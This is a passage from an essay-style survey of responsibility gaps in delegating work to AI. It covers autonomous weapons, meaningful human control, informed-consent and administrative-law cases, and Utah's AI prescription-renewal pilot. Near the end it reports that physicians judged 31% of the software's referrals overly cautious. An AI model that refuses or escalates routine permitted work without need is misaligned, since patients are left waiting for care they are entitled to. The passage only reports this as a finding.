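He chose to send a weapon that might attack the surrendering soldiers, even though he did not choose them as targets. If he knew the risk, he can answer for taking it. Sparrow could reply that recklessly deploying a weapon is a lesser wrong than ordering a massacre, so some of the blame still seems to belong to no one. Champagne and Tonkens, who made their "blank check" proposal in response to Sparrow, agree with him that someone must answer for everything done in a war. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command can solve the problem.

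Requiring a person to approve each attack would avoid the difficulty for a while, but Sparrow expects the pace of combat to make human approval a handicap. He also doubts that approval is always enough. A pilot who fires because software has wrongly marked an aircraft as hostile makes the final decision but relies on the software for the facts.

### Four gaps and meaningful human control

People can lose understanding and control for reasons unrelated to learning machines. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, point out that bureaucracies and companies already cause harm for which no individual is to blame. They distinguish four kinds of responsibility that can go missing:

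- **Culpability** is blame for wrongdoing. A self-driving car has an avoidable crash, but nobody involved in building, driving or regulating it could individually have predicted or prevented the crash.
- **Moral accountability** is the duty to explain oneself to other people. A doctor uses software to reach a diagnosis and cannot tell the patient the reasons for it.
- **Public accountability** is the same duty when officials owe it to citizens. Some American states used private contractors' software to allocate welfare benefits, and the contractors could not or would not explain its mistakes.
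- **Active responsibility** is the duty to prevent harm and promote shared goals. A manager at a technology company sincerely believes that her products benefit the public and that protecting users' privacy is not her job.

Matthias and Sparrow were mainly concerned with culpability. The welfare example is different because someone could have known how the software worked. A state that buys software without securing a right to an explanation causes its own ignorance, like the man who threw away the treadmill's booklet. The state's officials can answer for that.

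To close all four gaps, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci recommend meaningful human control, an idea from debates about autonomous weapons that Santoni de Sio had developed with Jeroen van den Hoven. Its first condition, tracking, requires the whole system, including the people and organisations around the machine, to respond to the relevant facts and human reasons. Its second, tracing, requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to know what it can and cannot do. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold her responsible for its behaviour, and be able to fulfil that role.

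Neither condition requires someone to watch the machine constantly. A self-driving car in a dedicated lane with signs it can read might satisfy both without a supervisor. The machine doesn't have to be explainable either. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think a commander who knows that a weapon is unpredictable and deploys it anyway can be culpable for the civilians it kills. This concedes a lot to the permissive view, because it means people can answer for an opaque machine as long as they understand its limits well enough to decide where to use it.

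Tracking is harder to apply, because people's reasons conflict. A passenger may want to arrive quickly while a regulator wants cars to go slowly near schools. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci suggest mapping everyone involved and what each wants from the system, but that does not settle whose reasons should prevail.

### Blaming the nearest person

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the operator on board, not the company. Federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber's safety procedures and its supervision of operators. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that the legal process relied on a narrow idea of control.

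A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argued that the nearest human operator can become a "moral crumple zone" in such cases, absorbing blame and protecting the technological system instead of the person. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Pilot error is an incomplete explanation, because years of automation had given the pilots little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

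The Uber operator could have watched the road, so she was not simply a scapegoat. But her employer had assigned her to watch a car that rarely needed her, and was partly responsible for how well a person could do that job.

Crumple zones make responsibility gaps harder to fix. An organisation can always make someone answerable by requiring a signature, but if the signer lacks the time, information or authority to intervene, the blame falls on the wrong person.

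### Can a machine give advice?

An adviser mostly tells people things, and Sparrow and Flenady argue in *The Testimony Gap* (2025) that a machine cannot really do this. They rely on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that speakers take responsibility for what they assert. If I tell you that a pipe is pure copper, I also commit myself to the claims that it conducts electricity and is not aluminium. You may ask for my reasons and criticise me if I have none.

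By this standard, a two-year-old who calmly announces that the house is on fire has not asserted it, because he does not grasp that he should get out. A parrot that reliably squawks "That is red!" at red things has not asserted anything either. Brandom considers the parrot at most a measuring instrument, and Sparrow and Flenady say the same of AI. They argue that because a machine cannot take responsibility for its words, its output gives people a reason to believe or do something only when a person vouches for it. They think this is easy to miss because a manufacturer or an expert has usually vouched for the machine already.

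Even if machines cannot make assertions, their output can be useful without someone to vouch for it, because evidence need not be an assertion. A thermometer that reads 39 degrees gives a parent reason to think that a child has a fever, and tree rings are evidence of a tree's age although nobody vouches for them. Brandom accepts that anyone who knows the parrot squawks reliably at red things can infer from its squawk that something red is nearby. Sparrow and Flenady also concede that it may be enough for a person with a record of good judgment to have observed a machine's reliability over time. They would add that this person is responsible for drawing the conclusion.

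Printed reference tables fit the argument better than thermometers do, because a nurse who looks up a dose relies on the people who compiled and checked the table, and those people can answer for an error. The user needs a reason to trust either one, but that reason may be a record of accuracy instead of someone's promise.

The argument still applies to the person who relies on the machine. If a patient challenges a treatment, a doctor cannot justify it just by saying that the software recommended it. She could justify it by explaining that the software had been right in 96 of 100 similar cases and that she had checked that this patient's case was similar. Giving advice can therefore be separated from accountability when someone has good evidence that the machine is reliable on that kind of question and can answer for using it. Such evidence is easier to get for a thermometer, which measures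 one thing, than for a chatbot, which may be excellent on common illnesses and poor on rare ones.

A particular use of a system may be unjustified even if the system is reliable. Sparrow and Flenady give the example of police using software to justify arrests in a community they have historically over-policed. Even if the software's predictions are accurate, the police have to defend acting on them.

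Their comparison with the two-year-old is less convincing now. They observe that ChatGPT can report that red things are coloured but cannot stop at a red light. Driverless cars do stop at red lights, so some machines can act on what they detect. The remaining difference is that a car cannot answer for failing to stop.

### Is there really a gap?

Some philosophers accept that machines can be unpredictable but deny that this creates a distinctive responsibility gap. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard argues that moral responsibility is a flexible process that can accommodate new technology. People can demand reasons from those who build and use a machine, and they can correct the machine itself. Like Masley's argument about repairing computers, Tigard's is better suited to preventing harm than to condemning it.

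Peter Königs, in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), asks people who believe in responsibility gaps to explain when the gaps occur and why they would matter. He tries to answer two common worries, that gaps have bad consequences and that they make wars unjust. This is a good challenge, because many apparent gaps are either accidents or cases where someone knowingly took a risk. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a related argument by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who note that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable. People accept this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that nobody has yet settled what counts as reasonable for AI, and that engineers should not settle it alone.

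In *Find the Gap* (2024), Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant argue from cognitive science that people, too, often fail to understand or control what they do. If opacity and weak control ruled out responsibility, few people would be responsible for anything. They think the problem is instead unequal vulnerability, because people are vulnerable to one another and to AI systems in ways that the systems are not vulnerable to people. A person who has wronged someone can feel that person's anger and lose the relationship, but a machine has nothing comparable at stake. This explains well why an apology from a chatbot seems empty. The argument is less helpful in the case of a person who signs for a machine's work, because even if I can answer for my own poorly understood behaviour, that does not mean I can answer for a machine's.

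Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) go furthest, arguing in *Artificial agents* that responsibility gaps are incoherent. They define a gap as a case where blame is fitting for something a machine or organisation did, but no human can be blamed for it. If blame is fitting, they say, there is a reason to assign it, and there can be a reason to do something only if it is possible, so fitting blame can always be assigned.

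The argument succeeds against that definition, but people can describe a gap without saying that blame is fitting. A patient may have a grievance, and it may be bad that nobody meets the conditions for answering it. Sparrow could likewise say that armies should not use weapons whose killings nobody can answer for, without claiming that any blame is left unassigned. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks acknowledge other useful ways to understand responsibility gaps.

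They are more persuasive about particular cases. Sometimes a harm is a pure accident, and nobody deserves blame. In other cases people overlook someone who is indirectly to blame, such as the safety officers who failed to install protection on a factory machine that later injured a worker. They also criticise Sparrow's comparison of the aircraft to a human pilot. If a machine is not a moral agent, a young child is a better comparison, and people do not usually think blame is missing when a young child causes harm.

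Veluwenkamp and Hindriks propose looking for control gaps instead. An agent has a control gap when it has less control than it morally should have, or should imitate, given the risk it poses to others. A drunk driver has one even if he gets home safely. Designers, manufacturers and regulators have a duty to close such gaps in machines. They can give operators meaningful control, add safety barriers, or restrict where a machine may operate, for instance by keeping drones away from built-up areas. In principle, they could also build machines that are moral agents.

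This is more useful for deciding what to delegate, because people can find and fix a control gap before anyone is hurt. It also means the same competency may be safe to delegate in one setting but not another. But someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and victims of a blameless accident may want an explanation, which Kiener's strict answerability would give them.

### The Accountability Horizon

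Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, try to turn the control view into a theorem. They treat responsibility for an outcome as a total of 1 that people and machines share, and they propose four axioms for sharing it legitimately:

- **Attributability:** only those who causally contributed to the outcome may have a share.
- **Foreseeability Bound:** an agent's share may not exceed the probability of that kind of outcome, given what the agent did and knew.
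- **Non-Vacuity:** at least one agent's share must reach a fixed minimum.
- **Completeness:** the shares must add up to 1.

The theorem concerns loops in which people and machines influence one another, as when a doctor reviews a program's recommendations and her response changes what the program recommends next. Each machine has an autonomy score between 0 and 1, found by multiplying how often it acts in ways its supervisor would not approve by how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that if the lowest score in the loop is Λ, there are outcomes that nobody in the loop can foresee with a probability above 1 − Λ. With n agents in the loop, their shares can then add up to at most n(1 − Λ). Completeness requires a total of 1, so the axioms conflict whenever Λ is greater than 1 − 1/n.

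In a loop of three agents, the threshold is two thirds. For an invented trading system with a score of 0.7, each share of responsibility can be at most 0.3 and the total at most 0.9, which leaves a tenth unassigned. An organisation would have to reduce the machines' autonomy, give responsibility to people who could not foresee the harm, or leave some of it unassigned. Systems without loops are exempt, however autonomous they are. This exemption might cover the rural cancer program that Matthias used to illustrate the problem.

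The Foreseeability Bound and Completeness axioms can conflict even without AI. Suppose a drunk driver has a one in a thousand chance of killing someone on the way home, and she does kill someone. No one else contributed, and she is plainly to blame. The bound limits her share to one thousandth, while Completeness requires her to have all of it. Tibebu and Shemtaga avoid this conflict below their threshold only by assuming that the probabilities add up to at least 1.

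Their limit on foresight is also doubtful. A machine may form its beliefs independently and still do the same thing nearly every time, so its colleagues can predict it well. Tibebu and Shemtaga tested 3,000 simulated systems, but this doesn't help with either problem. As they acknowledge, the simulations check the model's internal consistency, not whether it fits real systems.

Each of the four views of delegation conflicts with at least one of the axioms as stated. Supporters of the permissive view would reject the Foreseeability Bound, because a solicitor can be fully responsible for a routine claim she never saw. They could also deny that responsibility has a fixed total, since two people can each answer fully for the same harm.

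The control view fits the axioms better, but Matthias would reject Completeness because he accepts that nobody is responsible for some accidents. Sparrow would object that the model lets machines hold shares of responsibility. *From coder to creator* (Matthias, 2009) does propose criteria for holding machines legally responsible, but legal responsibility is different from blame.

People who think certain acts must be done in person would object that dividing up responsibility after a harm doesn't address their concern, since the false medical certificate was wrong even though it caused no harm. Those who would hold companies accountable would object to assigning every share of responsibility to an individual person or machine. Tibebu and Shemtaga themselves note that the impossibility disappears if it is enough that the group as a whole caused the outcome.

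## The view that some acts must be performed by the person who answers for them

If you forget a friend's wedding and your brother sends her a letter of apology in your name without telling you, you have not apologised, however good the letter is. Supporters of the third view think that some acts in medicine, government and war are like this, because who performs them is part of what they are. Even a flawless substitute would have done something else. Supporters of the control view object to machines that nobody can understand or steer, whereas the objection here would apply even to a machine that everyone understood and that never made a mistake.

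Forgiveness is harder to delegate than apology, because only the person who was wronged can forgive. Her sister cannot do it for her, even with permission. Promising is easier to delegate, because the law lets people authorize others to make commitments for them. An agent can bind a company to a contract, and so can the company's website. Even a wedding can have a stand-in. When Napoleon married Marie Louise of Austria in Vienna in 1810, her uncle took his place at the ceremony. But Napoleon had agreed to the marriage, and the uncle could not have agreed for him.

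The part of an act that someone must do personally may be small. You can copy an apology from a book or have software draft it, as long as you mean it when you send it. Supporters of this view therefore have to say which part of an act must be done personally, and why. This is harder for professional acts than for apologies, because people who want a particular surgeon or judge usually also want that person's skill.

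### Telling a patient before an operation

Consenting to surgery is the patient's own act, but someone has to tell her what she is consenting to. In *Shinal v. Toms* (2017), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania considered whether the surgeon must do this personally.

According to The Hospitalist, Megan Shinal had a twenty-minute consultation with Steven Toms in November 2007 about removing a brain tumour that had grown back. Toms could try to remove all of it, or remove part of it at less immediate risk. He later testified that she said she wanted to be there for her child, which he took to mean he should attempt full removal if the risk seemed reasonable. After deciding on surgery, she phoned with questions, which his physician assistant answered. The law firm Post & Schell notes that the consent form she signed did not mention partial removal. During the operation Toms punctured an artery,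 and Shinal suffered a stroke, brain damage and partial blindness.

Shinal sued, saying she would have chosen partial removal if she had understood the alternatives. The trial judge told the jury it could consider what any qualified assistant had told her, and the jury found for Toms. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial by four votes to three. The majority held that informed consent requires "direct communication between physician and patient" (quoted in Kramer and Tran, 2017, *Seismic Shift in Pennsylvania Medical Malpractice Informed Consent Cases*). *Delegation of Physician Responsibility in Obtaining Informed Consent* (2018) reports that the majority rejected Toms's argument that the information matters but its source does not.

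Baer (2017), dissenting in *Shinal v. Toms*, agreed that a surgeon cannot delegate the duty to obtain informed consent, but thought this meant only that the surgeon remains liable if the patient is poorly informed. Lawyers often use "non-delegable duty" in this sense, which allows other people to do the work. Baer noted that under Pennsylvania's statute consent is informed if the patient "has been given" a description of the procedure, its risks and the alternatives, wording that does not specify who must give the description. He also feared that surgeons would have to answer every patient's calls themselves, and that seriously ill people would wait longer to see them.

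The majority relied on an earlier ruling that hospitals have no duty to obtain consent because the duty belongs to the surgeon. A *New England Journal of Medicine* article, posted by the law firm Kline & Specter, points out that the earlier court had not considered whether the surgeon must obtain consent personally.

A better argument for the majority's result is that a patient might ask what the surgeon intends to do. An assistant could probably explain partial removal as well as Toms could. But if Shinal had asked how far Toms would go if the tumour turned out to be stuck to an artery, the answer would have depended on his intentions, which anyone else could only have reported. This is a good reason for the surgeon to have part of the conversation, but it doesn't require him to have all of it.

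The ruling lasted four years, until the governor signed a law in June 2021 that again let physicians delegate the task to qualified practitioners, as Stevens & Lee's *Back to 2017* describes. The bill permits delegation but does not require it, according to the Pennsylvania House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Note*. Since those practitioners can answer for what they tell patients, the change is weak evidence that software could take over the conversation.

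### Hearing the evidence and making the decision

American judges had faced a similar question decades earlier. In June 1933 the Secretary of Agriculture set the maximum rates that agencies could charge for trading livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The law required a "full hearing" first. An examiner took the testimony, and an acting secretary listened to the lawyers' arguments. The agencies alleged that the Secretary signed the order without hearing or reading any of the evidence, knowing only what his staff had told him in private.

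In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), livestock market agencies claimed that the US Secretary of Agriculture had taken responsibility for an order setting their rates without hearing the arguments. The acting secretary had heard them but took no responsibility for the order. Chief Justice Hughes, writing for the Supreme Court, held that the agencies were entitled to prove their claim and, if they did, to have the order set aside. If the acting secretary had also taken responsibility for the order, the only question would have been whether the Secretary could delegate the decision. Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear" and called this duty "not an impersonal obligation." Courts defer to an official's findings because they assume that the official has weighed the evidence.

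"Hearing" required less than it might seem to. Hughes allowed examiners to take evidence and subordinates to sift and analyse it. Before the US Supreme Court's second decision in *Morgan v. United States* (1938), the Secretary, Henry Wallace, testified that he had read parts of the bulky record to get a general idea of it. He had also read the agencies' briefs and a transcript of the argument, and discussed the proposed findings with officials. The court saw no need to ask how closely he had examined the evidence, but it struck down the order because of other defects in the hearing.

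Wallace later made a new order, and the agencies' lawyers questioned him at length about how he had reached it. They stressed that he had disregarded a memorandum in which one of his own officials had urged points in the agencies' favour. When the dispute reached the US Supreme Court for the fourth time, in 1941, Justice Frankfurter wrote that the Secretary "should never have been subjected to this examination". He compared Wallace to a judge, whose responsibility would suffer under such questioning.

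Officials still had a duty to consider the evidence, but it became very hard to enforce. Since *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), courts have required a strong showing of bad faith before anyone may question officials who gave their reasons at the time. An official who signs whatever her staff give her without considering the evidence breaks the rule in *Morgan*, but usually nobody can prove it. The rule therefore depends mainly on her conscience, which supporters of the third view may take as a reason to want a person in the role. A critic could reply that a safeguard nobody can inspect is weak, and that a machine would at least leave records.

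### An order that only the Secretary of State could make

In the United Kingdom, the *Carltona* principle normally lets officials make a minister's decisions. In *R v Adams (Northern Ireland)*, Kerr (2020) found an exception in the law on internment, which allowed detention without trial. In July 1973 a minister of state signed an interim custody order against Gerry Adams, who later led the political party Sinn Féin. Adams received prison sentences for two escape attempts. Decades later he learned that a government lawyer had advised in 1974 that the Secretary of State probably had to consider each order personally. There was no evidence that William Whitelaw, the Secretary of State when the order was signed, had considered Adams's case.

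Lord Kerr, writing for a unanimous Supreme Court, started with the wording of the 1972 legislation. One paragraph let the Secretary of State make an order where it appeared to him that someone was suspected of involvement in terrorism. The next allowed either him or a junior minister to sign an order "of the Secretary of State". Lord Kerr concluded that Parliament had separated making an order from signing it because it wanted the Secretary of State to make the decision himself.

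The seriousness of the power supported this reading, since it allowed the government to detain someone indefinitely without trial. The work was also manageable for one person, since Merlyn Rees, who became Secretary of State in March 1974, considered every order himself. The court ruled that Adams's detention had been unlawful and quashed his convictions for trying to escape.

On Kerr's reading, a junior minister could sign the order but not decide to make it. Organisations that use AI often do the reverse, letting a system make the decision and a person sign for it.

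But Kerr was interpreting one piece of legislation, and did not claim that only a Secretary of State could judge such a case properly. He distinguished an earlier ruling that let junior ministers set minimum terms for life prisoners, partly because there were so many of those cases, at least 274 in 1990. Workload is relevant to what Parliament intended, but it would be an odd consideration if the decision were personal in the way forgiveness is. Policy Exchange's *The Supreme Court's misunderstanding in the Gerry Adams case* (2020) criticised the ruling, and in 2023 Parliament passed legislation treating such orders as valid even if a junior minister had made them.

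### Habit and status

Protecting doctors' status is not a good explanation of *Shinal*, though a sceptic could say that these judges were protecting old habits or the status of ministers and surgeons. Doctors objected to the ruling, as Robeznieks reported for the American Medical Association (AMA) in *Informed-consent ruling may have "far-reaching, negative impact"*. They would hardly have complained about having to do more of the work themselves if the ruling had been meant to protect their status.

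The objection that these rules are just habit is harder to answer. Legislators reversed *Shinal* and the ruling in *Adams*, but no legislature could make your brother's letter count as your apology. The cases are therefore better evidence that the law sometimes has good reasons to assign a decision to a particular person. For example, someone who must personally defend a grave decision may think harder about it. This is a weaker claim than the one about apologies, but it could still justify keeping some decisions away from machines.

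### Choosing which risks to take

Two physicians, Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard, make a similar argument about medicine without relying on the law. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) describes their commentary in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*. They accept that AI can already match or exceed doctors at some diagnostic tasks, and expect it to take on more of them. But they argue that choosing tests, treatments and follow-up has no single correct answer, because it means deciding which risks a particular patient should accept. Clinical trials may offer little guidance for a patient who has several illnesses or whose goals differ from what the trials measured.

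Suppose an 80-year-old woman has an irregular heartbeat. A blood thinner would lower her risk of stroke but raise her risk of serious bleeding, and software may estimate both risks better than her doctor can. But she is a painter who dreads losing the use of her hand, she lives alone, and she has fallen twice this winter. Someone has to work out with her how much each of these matters.

Parsons and Rodman write that "deviating from the technically correct answer is often good medicine", and that someone must answer for the deviation. They think a doctor truly answers for it only if she still reasons about the decision and has a stake in the outcome. They expect a doctor who must answer for the result to weigh the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose".

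But a stake can also distort judgment. Studdert and colleagues (2005) surveyed 824 Pennsylvania specialists for *Defensive Medicine Among High-Risk Specialist Physicians in a Volatile Malpractice Environment*, and 93% reported practising defensive medicine, for example by ordering unnecessary tests to protect themselves from lawsuits. A surgeon who earns more by operating also has a stake in the decision, and so may the company that sells the software.

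Parsons and Rodman could reply that by a stake they mean concern for how the patient does. They point out that a doctor who expects to see the patient again will consider which choices would preserve the relationship if things go badly. This concern is different from fear of a lawsuit, though the same doctor may feel both. Whether such doctors choose better than software does is an empirical question. Their requirement that the doctor reason about the decision is easier to defend, because a doctor who had not done so could not explain to the painter why she recommended one risk over another.

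The AMA covers some of the same ground in *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), published in August. It lists five enduring responsibilities of physicians:

- preserving trust through human connection
- demonstrating and promoting clinical judgment
- leading the evolution of medical practice
- stewarding the responsible use of technology
- advancing the profession

The second responsibility is closest to Parsons and Rodman's argument. It includes balancing competing risks, making decisions that reflect a patient's goals, and providing accountability "that technology alone cannot". The AMA doesn't explain why technology alone cannot provide accountability, whereas Parsons and Rodman at least offer reasons. The last three responsibilities mostly concern the profession's role in the health system and are not acts that a patient needs her own doctor to perform.

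The suspicion about status is more plausible here than in *Shinal*, because the framework gives physicians a central part in deciding which work should remain physician-led. But the AMA says it isn't trying to preserve every task physicians now perform. *Defining the physician's role in the digital and AI era of medicine* describes the framework as a foundation for further work, not a detailed plan.

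### Taking moral conclusions on trust

A busy doctor might let software weigh the painter's risks and simply adopt its answer. Alison Hills gives a reason to object in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). In her example, Eleanor enjoys eating meat but realises that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Hills accepts that Eleanor may now know this. But Eleanor does not understand why it is wrong, so she cannot explain it in her own words or apply the reasons to a new case. If she gives up meat, she does the right thing without acting on the reasons that make it right.

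In *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference* (2009), Sarah McGrath calls moral deference "pure" when someone relies on another person for the moral answer itself, rather than for facts that bear on it. Trusting a pharmacologist about whether a drug causes bleeding seems normal, but trusting an expert about whether it is wrong to lie to a patient seems strange. The difference is puzzling if there are moral facts, since some people would presumably know them better than others.

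This may be partly because moral advice is hard to check. A doctor can learn that software was right about 96 of 100 diagnoses, but she has no comparable way to count how often it chose the right risk for a patient to take. Follow-up can show whether patients regret their treatment, but regret is an imperfect measure of whether the choice was wrong.

David Enoch argues in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014) that if you know a friend judges a certain kind of moral question better than you do, refusing to rely on her increases the risk that you will wrong someone else. He thinks it would be self-indulgent to take that risk just to understand the answer yourself.

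This reply is strong when other people would suffer from the mistake. But in the painter's case, the doctor's understanding matters for the patient as well as for the doctor's moral credit. The painter needs the reasons to make up her own mind, and a doctor who has accepted an unexplained verdict cannot give them to her. If the software gives reasons that the doctor can test and accept, the doctor is no longer simply deferring to it. The argument is therefore against adopting unexplained verdicts on moral questions, and it still allows a machine to advise on them.

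### Killing by machine

In war, the objection to a machine deciding in a person's place is often about dignity. Peter Asaro argues in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012) that a killing is arbitrary unless a human has considered whether to take that life. He compares this to due process in court, where someone has to ask whether the rules fit the case. Asaro thinks an automated process cannot do this, even if it applies the rules accurately.

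Christof Heyns, then the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, told the Human Rights Council in 2013 that a person should make the decision to use lethal force and take responsibility for the lives lost. In later work, he added that people selected by machines become mere targets, who cannot even hope to appeal to the enemy's humanity.

This argument would still apply if autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, which critics find hard to accept. Dieter Birnbacher argued in 2016 that such weapons threaten their victims' dignity no more than other weapons that cause similar harm. Artillery crews rarely see the people they kill, and a soldier who sees his victim may kill him out of hatred. Civilians might reasonably prefer the weapon less likely to hit them.

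Asaro and Heyns can reply that an artillery officer at least chose to fire on that position at that time, and could have decided not to. But this reply requires a person to decide on each attack, not each death, since the officer may know nothing about the individuals who will die. It also does not specify how carefully the officer has to consider the attack.

### Speaking for a patient who cannot

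Unlike people under attack, patients can sometimes choose who will decide for them, and they may prefer whoever decides better. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2026) tested how this might work with an AI agent. They asked 15 people in Singapore, all aged 40 or over, to train an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o to make resuscitation decisions for them. The participants told it their preferences and considered five scenarios. In the first they had a treatable illness, such as an infection, and in the last they had weeks to live and their relatives disagreed about what to do.

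The participants agreed with the agent 86.7% of the time. Sim and colleagues cite earlier research in which human proxies misrepresented patients' wishes in about a third of cases. Six of the fifteen participants could not name anyone they would trust as a proxy. However, the participants were conscious and had just told the agent what they wanted, which made its task easier than deciding years later for a patient who has fallen ill in a way nobody discussed. Fifteen participants are also too few to establish that the agent is more accurate than relatives. AI has improved a lot since GPT-4o, so accuracy may not be the main obstacle for long.

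This is a difficult case for the third view, because a proxy is usually supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen. If software predicts that choice better than her daughter does, insisting that the daughter decide seems to put a family role above the patient's wishes. Supporters can reply that the patient may want her daughter's response to circumstances neither of them expected, rather than a prediction, and may trust her daughter even knowing that she could get it wrong.

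Some participants saw the agent as a tool for helping people think about their preferences or for defending their wishes in a dispute. Others saw it as a proxy, with a person to approve its decisions. Sim and colleagues favour an advocate that learns a patient's values over time and speaks for her in discussions about care. In Singapore, doctors would still have to consider the patient's best interests, because neither a care plan nor a proxy's instructions about resuscitation bind them.

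A patient who chose such a system herself, knowing its error rate, would have good reason to want doctors to take its answer seriously. If a hospital used the same system for patients who had never agreed to it, its predictions might be just as accurate, but those patients would not have authorized its use to represent their wishes.

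## The view that accountability can move to companies, insurers or machines

Supporters of the fourth view argue that when software takes over a task, accountability should pass to whoever builds, deploys or insures the system, because they are better placed to compensate victims and prevent the next mistake. Suppose software renews an old prescription for a man whose kidneys have since begun to fail, and the drug makes him seriously ill. A doctor who had never met him signed the renewal, along with hundreds of other renewals that week. The company that built the software can pay his hospital bills and change the software, while disciplining the doctor would do neither. The company also sees far more cases than any one doctor does.

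Factory accidents offer a precedent. For much of the nineteenth century, injured workers had to prove that their employer had been careless to get compensation, and they often failed. Germany in 1884 and Britain in 1897 made employers or their insurance funds pay for many injuries at work regardless of fault, so nobody had to identify an individual to blame. This also made dangerous machinery more expensive to run.

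### Utah lets software renew prescriptions

In January 2026, Utah began the first state-approved programme in the United States in which AI helps decide whether to renew prescriptions, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). The software belongs to Doctronic, which also runs a free medical chatbot and sells video visits with doctors. A patient proves her identity, photographs her pill bottle and answers questions about side effects, allergies and other drugs. The software checks a national database of dispensed prescriptions, then either approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers her to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new drug or change a dose.

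The programme covers about 190 common drugs. It excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The last exclusion is less strict than its wording suggests, because the original list included levothyroxine for thyroid disease and metformin for diabetes, and doctors normally order regular blood tests for patients on either drug.

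Doctors are supposed to check fewer of the AI's decisions over time. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025, requires a physician to review every decision for the first 250 patients before the renewal reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision after the renewal reaches the pharmacy, and from then on they review only 5 to 10% of renewals each month. Medical Economics's *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026) describes the first stage as 250 renewals in each class of drug, which would keep doctors involved for longer.

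In the same agreement, Utah's licensing division promised not to enforce its rules against unlicensed practice over these renewals, as long as the company keeps to the terms. It also promised not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct rules against a doctor who is only the named prescriber for a renewal and has no direct contact with the patient. Patients keep all their rights to sue. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, a later agreement with another company, Legion Health, also waives some enforcement and preserves patients' legal remedies.

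This is almost the reverse of a moral crumple zone, since the doctor's name is on the prescription but the state has agreed not to discipline her for it. Oddly, the exemption seems to protect her only if she does no more than lend her name. If she looks into a case and misses something, the state could apparently still discipline her.

If the doctor does not answer for a bad renewal, the company is the obvious candidate. But Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) points out that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for the system. The terms stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals, because the company was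 in effect exercising a doctor's judgment. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, lists changes to the terms "to clarify liability" among the improvements to the programme.

Doctronic also says it has a first-of-its-kind malpractice policy for its AI, according to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026). However, liability insurance generally pays only what the insured company legally owes, so a patient could have faced a company that denied owing her anything. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace that courts had not settled whether such a company has a doctor's responsibility, mostly because nobody had asked them to decide.

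### The licensing board's objections and the early results

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the programme only after it had started. On 20 April, eleven of its fourteen members asked the state to suspend it immediately. They argued that every renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment, and that without one, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Officials refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) noted that physicians were still reviewing every renewal and that the board's role was advisory.

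The state's better argument is that ordinary renewals often fall short of the board's standard too. Doctors covering for colleagues approve queues of requests with little review, and Utah pharmacists may already give an emergency refill without the prescriber's permission. But the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy conceded that missing medical records matter most in chronic disease, which is what the programme treats. It recommended that Doctronic urge, but not require, patients to share their records or accept a free video visit.

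Utah has published results for the first five months of its AI prescribing pilot. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed in 91% of those, as TechTarget reported in *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results. The software referred the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, who considered 31% of those referrals overly cautious.

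Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the renewals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. If one of them asked for more information, a second physician looked at the case, and in 97% of cases at least one physician found the renewal appropriate. Because the second physician saw only cases the first had questioned, the second review could raise this figure but not lower it. The physicians also relied on information the software had gathered, so they could easily miss a problem its questions didn't cover.

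Agreement between doctors and software also does not guarantee good results for patients. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months after the launch, reported no serious safety incidents but also no robust evidence of benefits. Officials have since started an independent evaluation.

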